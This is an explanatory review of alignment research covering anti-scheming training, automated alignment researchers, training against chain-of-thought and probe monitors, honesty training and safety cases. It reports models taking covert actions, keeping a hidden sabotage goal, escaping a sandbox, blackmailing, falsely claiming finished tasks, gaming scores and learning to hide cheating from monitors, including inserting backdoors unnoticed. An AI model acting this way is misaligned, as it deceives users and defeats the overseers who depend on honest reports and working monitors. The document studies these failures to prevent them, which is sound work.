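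Other common remedies also left misalignment that appears only under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers as Python code. They still think these remedies can be worth using, since they often remove misalignment on ordinary prompts and make the conditional kind rarer. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its commercial models, so any misalignment it leaves matters in practice.

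*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent emergent misalignment by using synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being well aligned. The model affirmed this belief under direct questioning and defended it in debate. But the belief gave it no protection from emergent misalignment when it learnt to hack, whereas models with inoculation prompts scored about as well as models that had never learnt to hack. A model can therefore profess a belief convincingly even when that belief does not govern how it generalizes. This is a reason for caution about document training in general, although in Anthropic's experiments the models with the best knowledge of the constitution also tended to blackmail less.

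### Automated researchers

If simple changes to training work this well, AI agents might be able to find them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, reward hacking and revealing private information. They had first published the study under a less accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

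For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and received a score. It could see what the other agents had tried. It could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model or use any data from the tests. The score for each test was the share of the remaining safety gap that the method had closed:

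gap closed = (score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60% to 90% would have closed 75% of its gap to 100%. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and the overall score was the geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third gives 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

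According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods generally reduced misbehaviour in automated audits too, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents outperformed people, though the comparison is not decisive. The researchers asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures, and gave each of them up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, and the human figure is an average over single attempts. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human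 proposal. Because people could not test and revise their ideas, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them. This is sensible even if the best people would have won on equal terms, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and the human researchers were paid $150.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts in 60 hours, and its best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. These scores cover only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so they do not show that 2,400 examples can replace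 the rest of the training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Training a model not to scheme

A model has no particular reason to hide any of these failures. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a joint attempt to train away covert behaviour, where success is much harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The researchers used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, and did not think that current models were capable of its most worrying forms.

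Researchers used deliberative alignment to train versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. This method teaches a model to read a set of written principles and reason about them before it acts. The first principle forbids covert action and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply. The researchers hoped that a model reasoning from principles would be honest for the right reasons, rather than just learning which lies get caught.

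The training used a narrow set of situations in which the model had an incentive to break rules secretly. The 26 evaluations that followed covered a much wider range of behavior, including sabotage, deliberate underperformance and reward hacking, in over 180 environments. Different researchers built the evaluations independently, using different methods.

| | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions of being tested before | Mentions of being tested after |
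|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The remaining covert actions were rare but sometimes serious. In some cases the model ignored the principles, and in a few it invented new ones or badly misrepresented existing ones.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) tested whether evaluation awareness explained part of the fall in covert actions by editing o3's written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being evaluated made the model take more covert actions, and inserting them made it take fewer. The right-hand columns show that the training had increased this awareness.

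The test awareness that the models put into words cannot account for the whole fall in covert actions. If every response in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, its covert rate would have been at most 4.9% (0.4% + 4.5%), still well below the original 13%. The same assumption gives 5.8% for o4-mini, compared with 8.7% originally. This rough calculation leaves out awareness that the models never mentioned, and nobody knows how common that was.

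Training showed a smaller benefit in a test closer to ordinary use. OpenAI used a set of conversations representative of real ones, with prompts that might lead a model to deceive, such as by claiming to have fixed a user's code when it had not. Training reduced deception in these conversations from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured this differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why the improvement was not larger. Awareness of being tested is one possible reason.

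The researchers also tested their method on a model organism, a version of o4-mini that they had trained to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. They called the successor GPT-5 but never gave the model access to the real GPT-5. This training made the model more prone to other kinds of covert action too. Anti-scheming training then suppressed the goal almost everywhere. The model seemed to follow the principles consistently, but further probing revealed cases in which it abandoned them to pursue the old goal. The researchers knew what to probe for because they had put the goal there. An ordinary developer without that knowledge might reasonably have concluded that the model was fixed. The experiment was also easier than the case Apollo fears most, because nobody had taught the model to resist the training.

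This study is the clearest example of Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem, in which better behaviour and better concealment look alike. The breadth of the improvement and the models' habit of applying the principles in their reasoning are evidence of real change. The increase in test awareness and the surviving hidden goal are evidence against it. OpenAI concludes that developers probably need tools that reveal a model's motivations. It used the models' written reasoning for this purpose, which was possible only because training had not pushed the models to make that reasoning look good.

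Even a real change may not last. After further training in skills such as coding, the trained o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. This was still far below the original 8.7%, but the model had begun to follow the principles a little less strictly. Apollo does not consider the method, as studied, sufficient for future models.

### Problems that training has not solved

Some failures appear only when a model works on its own for a long time. The OpenAI model that spent an hour escaping its sandbox to post on GitHub had shown no such behaviour in the tests available at the time. After seeing the problem, OpenAI found that models remembered their instructions less well as a task went on. Training a model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer.

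Chen and colleagues expect automated research to be slowed by failures that show up only occasionally, over several days of work. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour to train and score, but testing a single idea for such failures may take many long runs. The researchers worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

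Better tests would not solve every problem of this kind. Carlsmith gives the example of jailbreaks, which developers can recognise but have struggled to train away, even though the models are able to refuse and the experiments are safe to run. He suggests that developers may lack enough of the right data, or that something else in the training process is at fault. In such cases, more verification would mostly confirm what is already known. OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users, but the company could not correct this in time for the planned release. The automated researchers had clear scores to aim at and many attempts, but in their least successful case they closed only about a quarter of the gap.

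These examples support the view that shaping can be the limiting factor in alignment. The evidence is strongest for visible faults in current models, where people can still read the outputs and write good training examples. Leike describes this as doing alignment "on easy mode". Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, told Transformer that many methods start to fail once models far exceed human ability.

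### Whether anyone would know without the tests

Users would have noticed some of this progress, such as a coding assistant no longer tampering with their tests, but hardly a drop in how often models attempt blackmail, which almost never comes up in ordinary use. Anthropic found the blackmail problem because Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment it assessed during training.

Tests also helped Anthropic's researchers find the remedy. They compared two datasets of similar size in which the assistant resisted temptation in every example. They had expected the plainer one to work, but it left misbehaviour at 15%, while the other reduced it to 3%. Without the tests, they might well have trained their next model on the plainer dataset and believed they had solved the problem, when the model would have been only slightly safer.

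A single test would not have been enough either. Sonnet 4.5 looked better on the blackmail scenarios than on tests less like its training, and the inoculated models looked worse after Dubiński and colleagues changed the format of the questions. Chen and colleagues found that when agents aimed at only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalize. Their results also depended on a monitor that checked the agents' work and flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

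Better training may soon be easy to develop where good tests exist, but without them the agents have no target to work toward. The undetected errors described in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* are a particular danger in that case, because developers could believe they had aligned their next model when they had not. The engineers with the cluster software could keep training a model on jobs small enough for them to check until it wrote honest code every time, but they would still have no way to score its work on the job that made them hesitate.

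## Methods that both train and check

Anthropic's researchers compared two datasets by training models on them and testing those models, so they were shaping and verifying at once. Many methods in alignment research do both, which makes it harder to say where an additional researcher should go. A check that helps train a model may also stop being a good check of that model.

### Guiding training with a detector

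A misbehaviour detector speeds up shaping by letting researchers compare training methods quickly. Redwood Research adds that researchers could also train models against the detector, and that both uses work better the more robust it is.

Training against a detector means lowering a model's reward whenever the detector flags its behaviour. A model can avoid the penalty by behaving well, or by behaving badly in a way the detector misses. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of these the model finds.

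Matt MacDermott illustrates the danger with a thought experiment in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. Developers have a list of training ideas, but a model trained with a random one has only a 10% chance of being aligned. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. However, a misaligned model that fails would need only a slight change to pass.

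If the developers penalise failing the test during training, MacDermott expects the chance of an aligned model to stay at about 10%, because the misaligned ones will learn to pass. If they save the test for the end, discard any model that fails and start again with another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. The odds were 1:9 before the test, and a pass multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which makes them 1:1.

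He compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds" into French. The first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts the question and the prize on a poster, so the first passer-by looks up the answer.

Saving the test is expensive because only 18% of the models in this example would pass, so the developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. The method also depends on some of the ideas being good. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of models are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. One commenter expected the ideas to succeed or fail together, since alignment may be easy enough for many of them to work or too hard for any to work.

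*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects that training on a test can also make more models aligned, which raises the prior odds in the earlier formula even if the likelihood ratio falls. In MacDermott's example, training on the test would be better if it made more than half of the models aligned, even if every model then passed and the test became worthless. The reply suggests that this could happen early in training, when a model is too weak to fake good values and the values it acquires may last. Later, training on the same test may only teach the model to fake them.

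### Experiments on training against monitors

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that reviews this research, the model learnt to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. The researchers had deliberately hidden the model's actions from the monitor to study the effect of penalising the reasoning alone. One commenter thought this made concealment the easiest way to avoid the penalty. If the monitor had also seen the actions, the model might have found it easier to solve the problems honestly.

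A separate experiment at Anthropic fits that suggestion. Researchers trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to insert backdoors into code without alerting a monitor. The model used its reasoning to devise more sophisticated backdoors when the monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When it faced both monitors at once, it could no longer use reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning.

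In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) looked more closely at how evasion develops. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function that ran the tests. They penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged an answer. The monitor was either a probe of the model's activations or a much larger language model acting as a judge. They repeated each experiment ten times, and in most runs the model still learnt to cheat.

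When trained against the probe, the model first found forms of cheating that the probe already missed, and later also changed its internal representations so that the probe responded less. When trained against the judge, it learnt to make cheating look innocent. With the judge, 29% of cheating answers had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a monitor.

The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked during it. Wong and colleagues compared them with artificial monitors that gave the right answer except in a random 10% or 30% of cases. The artificial monitors prevented cheating at least as well as real ones of the same or higher accuracy, because a model can learn to exploit consistent errors but not random ones. With the 90% accurate artificial monitor, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earned about 1.25,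 so the model had a reason to be honest.

Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better but increased the pressure to evade the probe. In the harshest setup, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers, because it had learnt to evade the probe instead of solving the problems. When the researchers dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, the model did not change its representations to evade the probe, though it could still cheat in ways the probe missed.

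Wong and colleagues built a more specialised probe from examples of this loophole, and it stopped the cheating. In new runs, however, the model still shifted its representations away from the probe. A developer looking only at the answers would have seen a complete success and would not have known that the probe was becoming unreliable.

Better design can help substantially. The researchers also rewarded the model for writing detailed biographies, which led it to invent facts. Using a more capable, more sensitive judge and easier tasks reduced this reward hacking by 86%, while improving the probe reduced it by only 9%. These results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning before it answered, on tasks where the researchers knew exactly what cheating looked like. Developers of larger models will often not know this.

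### Keeping some checks out of training

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda defends such research against the view that using interpretability in training is "the most forbidden technique". *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes his argument that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that a model's internals might show whether it acted for the right reasons. He worries more about training against a probe that developers keep retraining than against a fixed one, because after training against a fixed probe they can probably build a new one that works.

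Bronson Schoen replied that developers need a detector they have kept out of training. If they train on behaviour, they can still examine the model's reasoning, and then its internals. If they train directly on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have no other way to check whether it is really gone. He also feared that companies would use such a method whenever it was useful, unless someone had already shown that it taught models to conceal bad behaviour. Nanda answered that internals provide more than one source of evidence, since a different kind of probe might still work after one had failed.

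How informative a pass is therefore depends on how developers have used the check. Training on it changes the model repeatedly during a run. Using it to choose among finished runs changes only which models are kept, so it puts much less pressure on each one, although every retry makes a pass less informative, as nostalgebraist's objection showed. A held-out check affects nothing until the final decision, but it stops being held out if developers respond to a failure by adjusting the training and rerunning the check.

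Keeping a check out of training doesn't guarantee that it will still work. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three other judges not used in training lost between 30% and 34%. The model had learnt tricks that worked on language models in general, or at least on these four. Researchers could use AuditBench to test whether auditing methods have the same problem, by training a model against one method and measuring how much worse the others become.

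OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought as a held-out check. Its guidelines of 29 September 2026, as reported by The Indian Express, recommend that automated graders, the models that score answers during training, not see the reasoning. They also recommend tracking how often a model recognises a test and setting blocking thresholds.

The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for its recent models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports evidence that made OpenAI less concerned about these incidents. The company still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning less useful for monitoring, so it kept its policy. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with the analysis.

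### Preserving monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Developers can make it a goal of training by avoiding methods that damage it and looking for ones that improve it. They need a way to measure it, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests that do this. OpenAI has since released much of this test suite and added results to the system cards of several earlier models, going back to o3. Researchers can now check whether a new training method makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

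*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a paper in which Kaufmann and colleagues tried to predict which rewards make a model's reasoning less monitorable. The danger comes from a conflict between what training rewards in the reasoning and what it rewards in the answer, as when a model earns reward for cheating but loses it for mentioning the cheating. Their experiments confirmed that training with such a conflict makes reasoning less monitorable. They expected unrelated rewards to do no harm.

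Hiding the reasoning from graders avoids this conflict but may not be enough to keep the reasoning monitorable. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models with flawed rewards that applied only to the final answer. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. Some answers were three times the limit, even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within it. Across three models and three tasks, a monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of reward-hacking answers on average.

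Yan and Hewitt then found a way to expose the flaw. They took answers from the training run that had earned different rewards and asked a language model to infer and describe what the reward favoured. They kept the description that best helped an untrained model score well, and trained with it in the prompt. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and one model wrote in its reasoning, "We need to produce buggy solution".

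Like inoculation prompting, this method changes the prompt but not the reward. It contributes more to verification than to shaping, since it exposes the cheating without reducing the model's disposition to cheat. Developers do not need to know about the flaw in advance, because they can infer it from the rewards. Relying on the rewards also means that the method would not reveal a hidden goal that had no effect on them.

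### Training a model to report its own goals

If developers could train a model to be truthful about itself, engineers using it could ask whether it had put a backdoor in their code. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) argues for training models to report their intentions and knowledge honestly. He thinks reasoning written for other purposes would generally reveal these only by accident.

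Training with a lie detector can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a probe-based lie detector to help label the answers a model learnt from. Human labellers preferred deceptive answers unless the detector caught them. According to the summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, models trained by reinforcement learning with a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies learnt to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. Models lied less than 25% of the time if the detector caught over 80% of lies, if training kept them close to their honest starting point, or if they learnt from a fixed set of answers instead of generating their own.

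These results support training for honesty when the detector is good. But Cundy and Gleave also found that their detector relied partly on superficial features, and they constructed an example by hand that exploited this. They could measure honesty because their data paired truthful answers with deceptive ones. Nobody has comparable pairs for a model's statements about its own goals.

The choice of score matters too. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives the example of rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes. An honest model with minor faults would then score worse than a dishonest one that admits nothing. Asking "are you aligned?" and penalising a "no" has a similar problem, since a capable model will learn to say yes whether or not it is honest.

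Researchers could test honesty training on model organisms, whose goals they know, by comparing each model's report with its goal. They would also need to include models without the goal, because AuditBench models that researchers steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have. Even if the training did well on this test, a scheming model could still report accurately on everything its developers might verify and lie only about its plans.

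Honesty training is therefore more promising for models that have flaws but no strong reason to conceal them. For a model with a reason to lie, developers would need evidence of its honesty beyond its own reports.

### Assurance from the training process

Developers may be able to gain confidence in a model by studying the process that produced it. In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai treats that process as a program that takes an environment and outputs a trained model. Developers would create many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated people, and define failure for each, such as an AI taking control. They would then run the whole training process in every environment. Because the environments are simulated, developers could let the tests continue until a disaster occurred, which nobody could allow in reality.

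If developers drew n environments at random and none ended in failure, they could apply the earlier 3/n rule to the training process. After 300 runs without a failure, they could be 95% confident that the process fails in fewer than 1% of environments of that kind. But each run includes training a model, and Kalai acknowledges that the method must become more efficient to be practical.

The guarantee also depends on the real world being a plausible draw from the same collection of environments as the simulations. Kalai argues that a broad range of simulations is more likely to catch a problem than a single detailed one, which guarantees nothing if that simulation is wrong. A model trained only on synthetic data might also find it harder to recognise its world as artificial, since it would know nothing about the real one. But running more simulations would not help if they all left out the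 same important feature of reality.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, rely on a theory of what training rewards. In debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a person judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that each system will expose the other's errors, so that honesty wins even on questions the judge could not have answered alone. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. It makes four claims:

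1. Training has brought the debaters close to the point where each is playing its best possible strategy.
2. At that point, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The theory's first claim is difficult to verify. A model might avoid trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, it could withhold a good counterargument that it did not want people to know about. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and it could make training look complete when it was not. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule it out, and they expect to need new methods for examining a model's internals. They still think ruling it out would be easier than looking for scheming, because developers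 would only need to show that the model was not giving up much reward.

The second claim requires human judgements reliable enough to reward correct answers, and a form of debate in which nobody can win with a false argument that is too complicated to refute. So far, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when they had little or no such advantage.

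The last claim restricts the method to work in which a few bad decisions cannot do much damage before training corrects the model. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline datacentre for, say, 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. Work on the cluster software would probably not qualify, because a single backdoor in the code that controls access could do much damage. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines, but they are hopeful that better techniques could change this.

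Hubinger proposes first testing a training setup on model organisms, which are models whose misalignment developers can measure, to see which kinds of misalignment it removes and which it leaves. He wants developers to be able to "one-shot" alignment, which means trusting a training setup even when they cannot tell whether the resulting model is aligned. He also wants a science of generalization that could predict the outcome of training, partly by tracing which training data led to which behaviour.

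OpenAI and Apollo Research ran something like a small rehearsal when they applied their anti-scheming training to a version of o4-mini with a hidden goal of sabotage. The goal partly survived, so even this one rehearsal revealed a serious weakness in the method. A series of successful rehearsals would give assurance only if they resembled the real case closely enough.

That resemblance is the main assumption, and it is open to doubt because implanted flaws may be unusually easy to find and remove. Hubinger worries most about goals that could emerge when developers train models on long real-world tasks. He thinks researchers can already use model organisms to study this, although commercial models have had little such training. If the organisms acquired their goals through similar training, a successful rehearsal would be much stronger evidence.

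### When the same test trains a model and clears it

After training on a test, a developer can no longer use the test's earlier error rates. In the earlier calculation, 200 of 1,000 models were unsafe, and the audit caught 120 of them. Suppose the developers train against that audit, and half of the 120 become safe while the other half learn to pass. The safe models that used to fail also learn to pass.

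All thousand models now pass the audit and 860 of them are safe, so the developers can be 86% confident that a model that passes is safe. If they treated the audit as independent of the better training, they would multiply the new odds by the old factor of 2.25 and overestimate their confidence at 93%. If they had kept the audit out of training, they could have been 90% confident in each model that passed, but they would have had to discard the 200 that failed. Training on the audit would match that confidence only if it fixed at least 100 of the 120 unsafe models that originally failed.

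The developers could justify the 93% by running a second audit of the same quality whose errors were independent of the first's. If the models' tricks also worked on the second audit, and it caught 40% of unsafe models instead of 60%, a pass would justify only about 90% confidence that a model was safe. The developers would need a check that those tricks did not fool in order to find out how many of the 120 models training had made safe.

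## Which limit researchers expect to bind first

The developers in that example ran short of independent checks. Researchers disagree about whether real developers will first run short of checks, training methods that work, or time.

A limit binds if a shortage of one input stops progress even when the other inputs improve. In the earlier calculation, neither training nor auditing ever binds, because improving one can make up for a weakness in the other. But verification binds if developers can no longer tell which of their earlier models turned out well, because better training then cannot raise their justified confidence. Shaping binds if the audits work but every model fails them.

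Few researchers use the term, but what they recommend usually implies an answer.

### The plan to automate alignment research

In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic than ever because developers can measure how well aligned current models are and fix much of what they find with simple changes to training. He does not expect this to last once people can no longer understand what a model is doing. Improving the model would then be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust, and he regards that problem as unsolved.

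Leike doesn't think people have to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence directly. He thinks they have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and well enough aligned that they trust it with that research more than they trust themselves. The model would then work on the problem. Leike thinks people could follow its work, since alignment research is their own field. He adds that if people can find a solution at all, a model with their abilities can too.

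By the end of 2025, Claude was already writing almost all of the research code and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, managers working on alignment said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

By Leike's own account, the plan is weakest on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. His colleagues spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise such tasks and made little progress. He hopes to get around the problem, because several parts of alignment research now have a score. One such score, performance gap recovered (PGR), measures how much a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher:

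PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and the student reaches 80% by learning from the teacher's answers but would reach 90% if it learned from correct answers. The PGR is then two thirds. An automated researcher can test one idea after another against a number like this. Where there is no such number, Leike suggests letting models try many ideas and then replicating the most interesting results many times.

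Carlsmith supports the same plan and says more about where it could fail. He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. For the first, they only need to see whether a number went up. For the second, which he calls normal science, they run experiments or check proofs. For the third, conceptual research such as philosophy or futurism, they can do little except think about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating everything except conceptual research. The resulting AI researchers could do a great deal of experimental work on better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

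People could benefit from this without handing over control. They could let an automated process run and step in only when they saw a problem. But they would have to recognise the problem, and Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance can always make up for a lack of expertise. He finds it hard to imagine average online crowd workers judging new string theory research, whatever tools they had.

### Mistakes without sabotage

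In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute question plans like Leike's, even for models that are not scheming. They consider a process in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. At each step, the agents and people produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming.

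If researchers find no way to align the next model, shaping is the binding limit, but they know they have failed and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about an assessment that looks convincing but contains errors nobody has noticed. In that case verification has failed, and researchers carry on because they believe they have succeeded.

They expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to spot than errors in human research, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI will also make some mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Current models already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding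 task 29% of the time.

Correct research can also mislead when someone puts it together badly. In one of their examples, an agent writes ten papers that each give evidence that its successor isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the developers begin 80% confident that the successor is safe, and each paper multiplies the odds by 1.5. Treated as independent, ten papers multiply the odds by about 58 and leave a 0.4% chance that it is unsafe. Now suppose there is a one in five chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that the papers are then worthless. The chance that the model is unsafe becomes:

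0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 20% ≈ 4.3%

This is ten times the first estimate. The figure could not fall below 4%, no matter how many more papers the agent wrote using the same theory.

Replicating results, as Leike suggests, would catch accidental errors, but the same model might well repeat an error of judgement every time. A commenter on his essay argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas one model may do most of the automated research. The commenter adds that a model makes dozens of small, fuzzy judgements whenever it writes code, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so people can't catch them all by double-checking a few tasks.

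Human researchers have similar weaknesses. As Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, physicists long believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it. Later experiments and theories corrected the error. Physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

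One remedy is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing new ones. This approach is limited by how well the existing tests measure honesty. Another remedy is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Debate and similar methods can do this for an argument in which each step follows from the last, but Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that properly recombines many uncertain and related pieces of evidence.

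They do not estimate how common undetected errors would be, which is the best reason to doubt that the problem is as serious as they fear. To learn more before researchers rely on the plan, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents redo research projects whose results appeared after the agents' training data ended. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI assistance.

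### When misalignment stops being easy to see

Hubinger also supports automating alignment research, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) he argues that people must keep working on the hardest parts themselves. He expects automation to be gradual, so people may still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive. They also have to align the automated researcher, which may require solving some of those problems first. If they have never worked on the problems, they will struggle to judge its progress. Competition between companies may also leave the automated researcher too little time to finish.

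He thinks current models are mostly well aligned, but he takes limited comfort from this because the misaligned behaviour found so far was easy to detect. Models wrote out their bad reasoning in full, and testers could provoke the behaviour with invented scenarios. Developers can usually train a model to act for the right reasons when they can see its reasons, so these successes are weak evidence of how well training would work on a model that hides them.

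Hubinger expects such models partly because of the characters a model can play. It can imitate an AI from science fiction or act on its own guess about how a real superintelligence would behave, and either character might be good or bad. A weak model plays a superintelligence poorly, so training for high scores favours the science-fiction characters, which Hubinger thinks produced the melodramatic blackmail of 2025. As models improve, he argues, the same training will begin to favour superintelligent characters, and a bad one would be much better at hiding.

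He worries most about training models to achieve things in the world over long periods, as an AI chief executive would. In early 2024 he had given this a 20% to 25% chance of being catastrophic, more than either of the other routes to misalignment he considered. The argument runs as follows:

1. Such tasks reward a model for acquiring resources and power.
2. Success over long periods requires consistent pursuit of a goal, so enough of this training will produce an agent with long-term goals.
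3. Most agents with long-term goals will pretend to be aligned in order to keep those goals.
4. An agent that pretends well earns the same rewards whatever its goals are, so training stops correcting them.

If the fourth step is right, neither better rewards nor more tests of the same behaviour can help at that stage. Hubinger therefore wants developers to look inside the model. He sees no fundamental reason for this to become harder as models improve. A more capable model can behave better in a test, but it isn't clear that it also gets better at not thinking about the test. He also wants stronger character training, so that a model's good character can withstand rewards that encourage bad behaviour.

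The second step is the easiest to dispute. A model might learn to run a business for a year by following its instructions, without caring what happened afterwards. Companies had done little training of this kind when Hubinger wrote, so he had no direct evidence that it would produce agents with goals of their own.

Carlsmith's four steps for generalizing from safe inputs to dangerous ones show how closely the two kinds of research depend on each other:

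1. Get the model to follow instructions on safe inputs, and check accurately that it does. This is mostly shaping, but the checking is verification.
2. Make sure that the model isn't faking its good behaviour. Training can make faking less likely, but only verification can rule it out.
3. Study how models generalize until there is good reason to think that this one will also follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it will meet. This needs both, since researchers have to vary the training and observe the results.
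4. Give the model instructions that forbid it to seize power on those inputs. This is neither training nor testing, though training has to make the model obey.

Carlsmith expects the second step to be the hardest, so verification is the most likely limit in his scheme. But the first step may fail earlier, because the engineers with the cluster software cannot tell whether their model followed its instructions, even on a task that gave it no opportunity to take over the world.

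### Monitoring as the first limit

In November 2025, Hubinger could still take some comfort from models writing down their bad reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, 2025), a paper with 40 co-authors, had already warned that developers might lose this evidence and asked them to consider how their decisions affected it. In September 2026, Axios reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that GPT-6 Astra performed better than its predecessors but was also better at avoiding monitoring.

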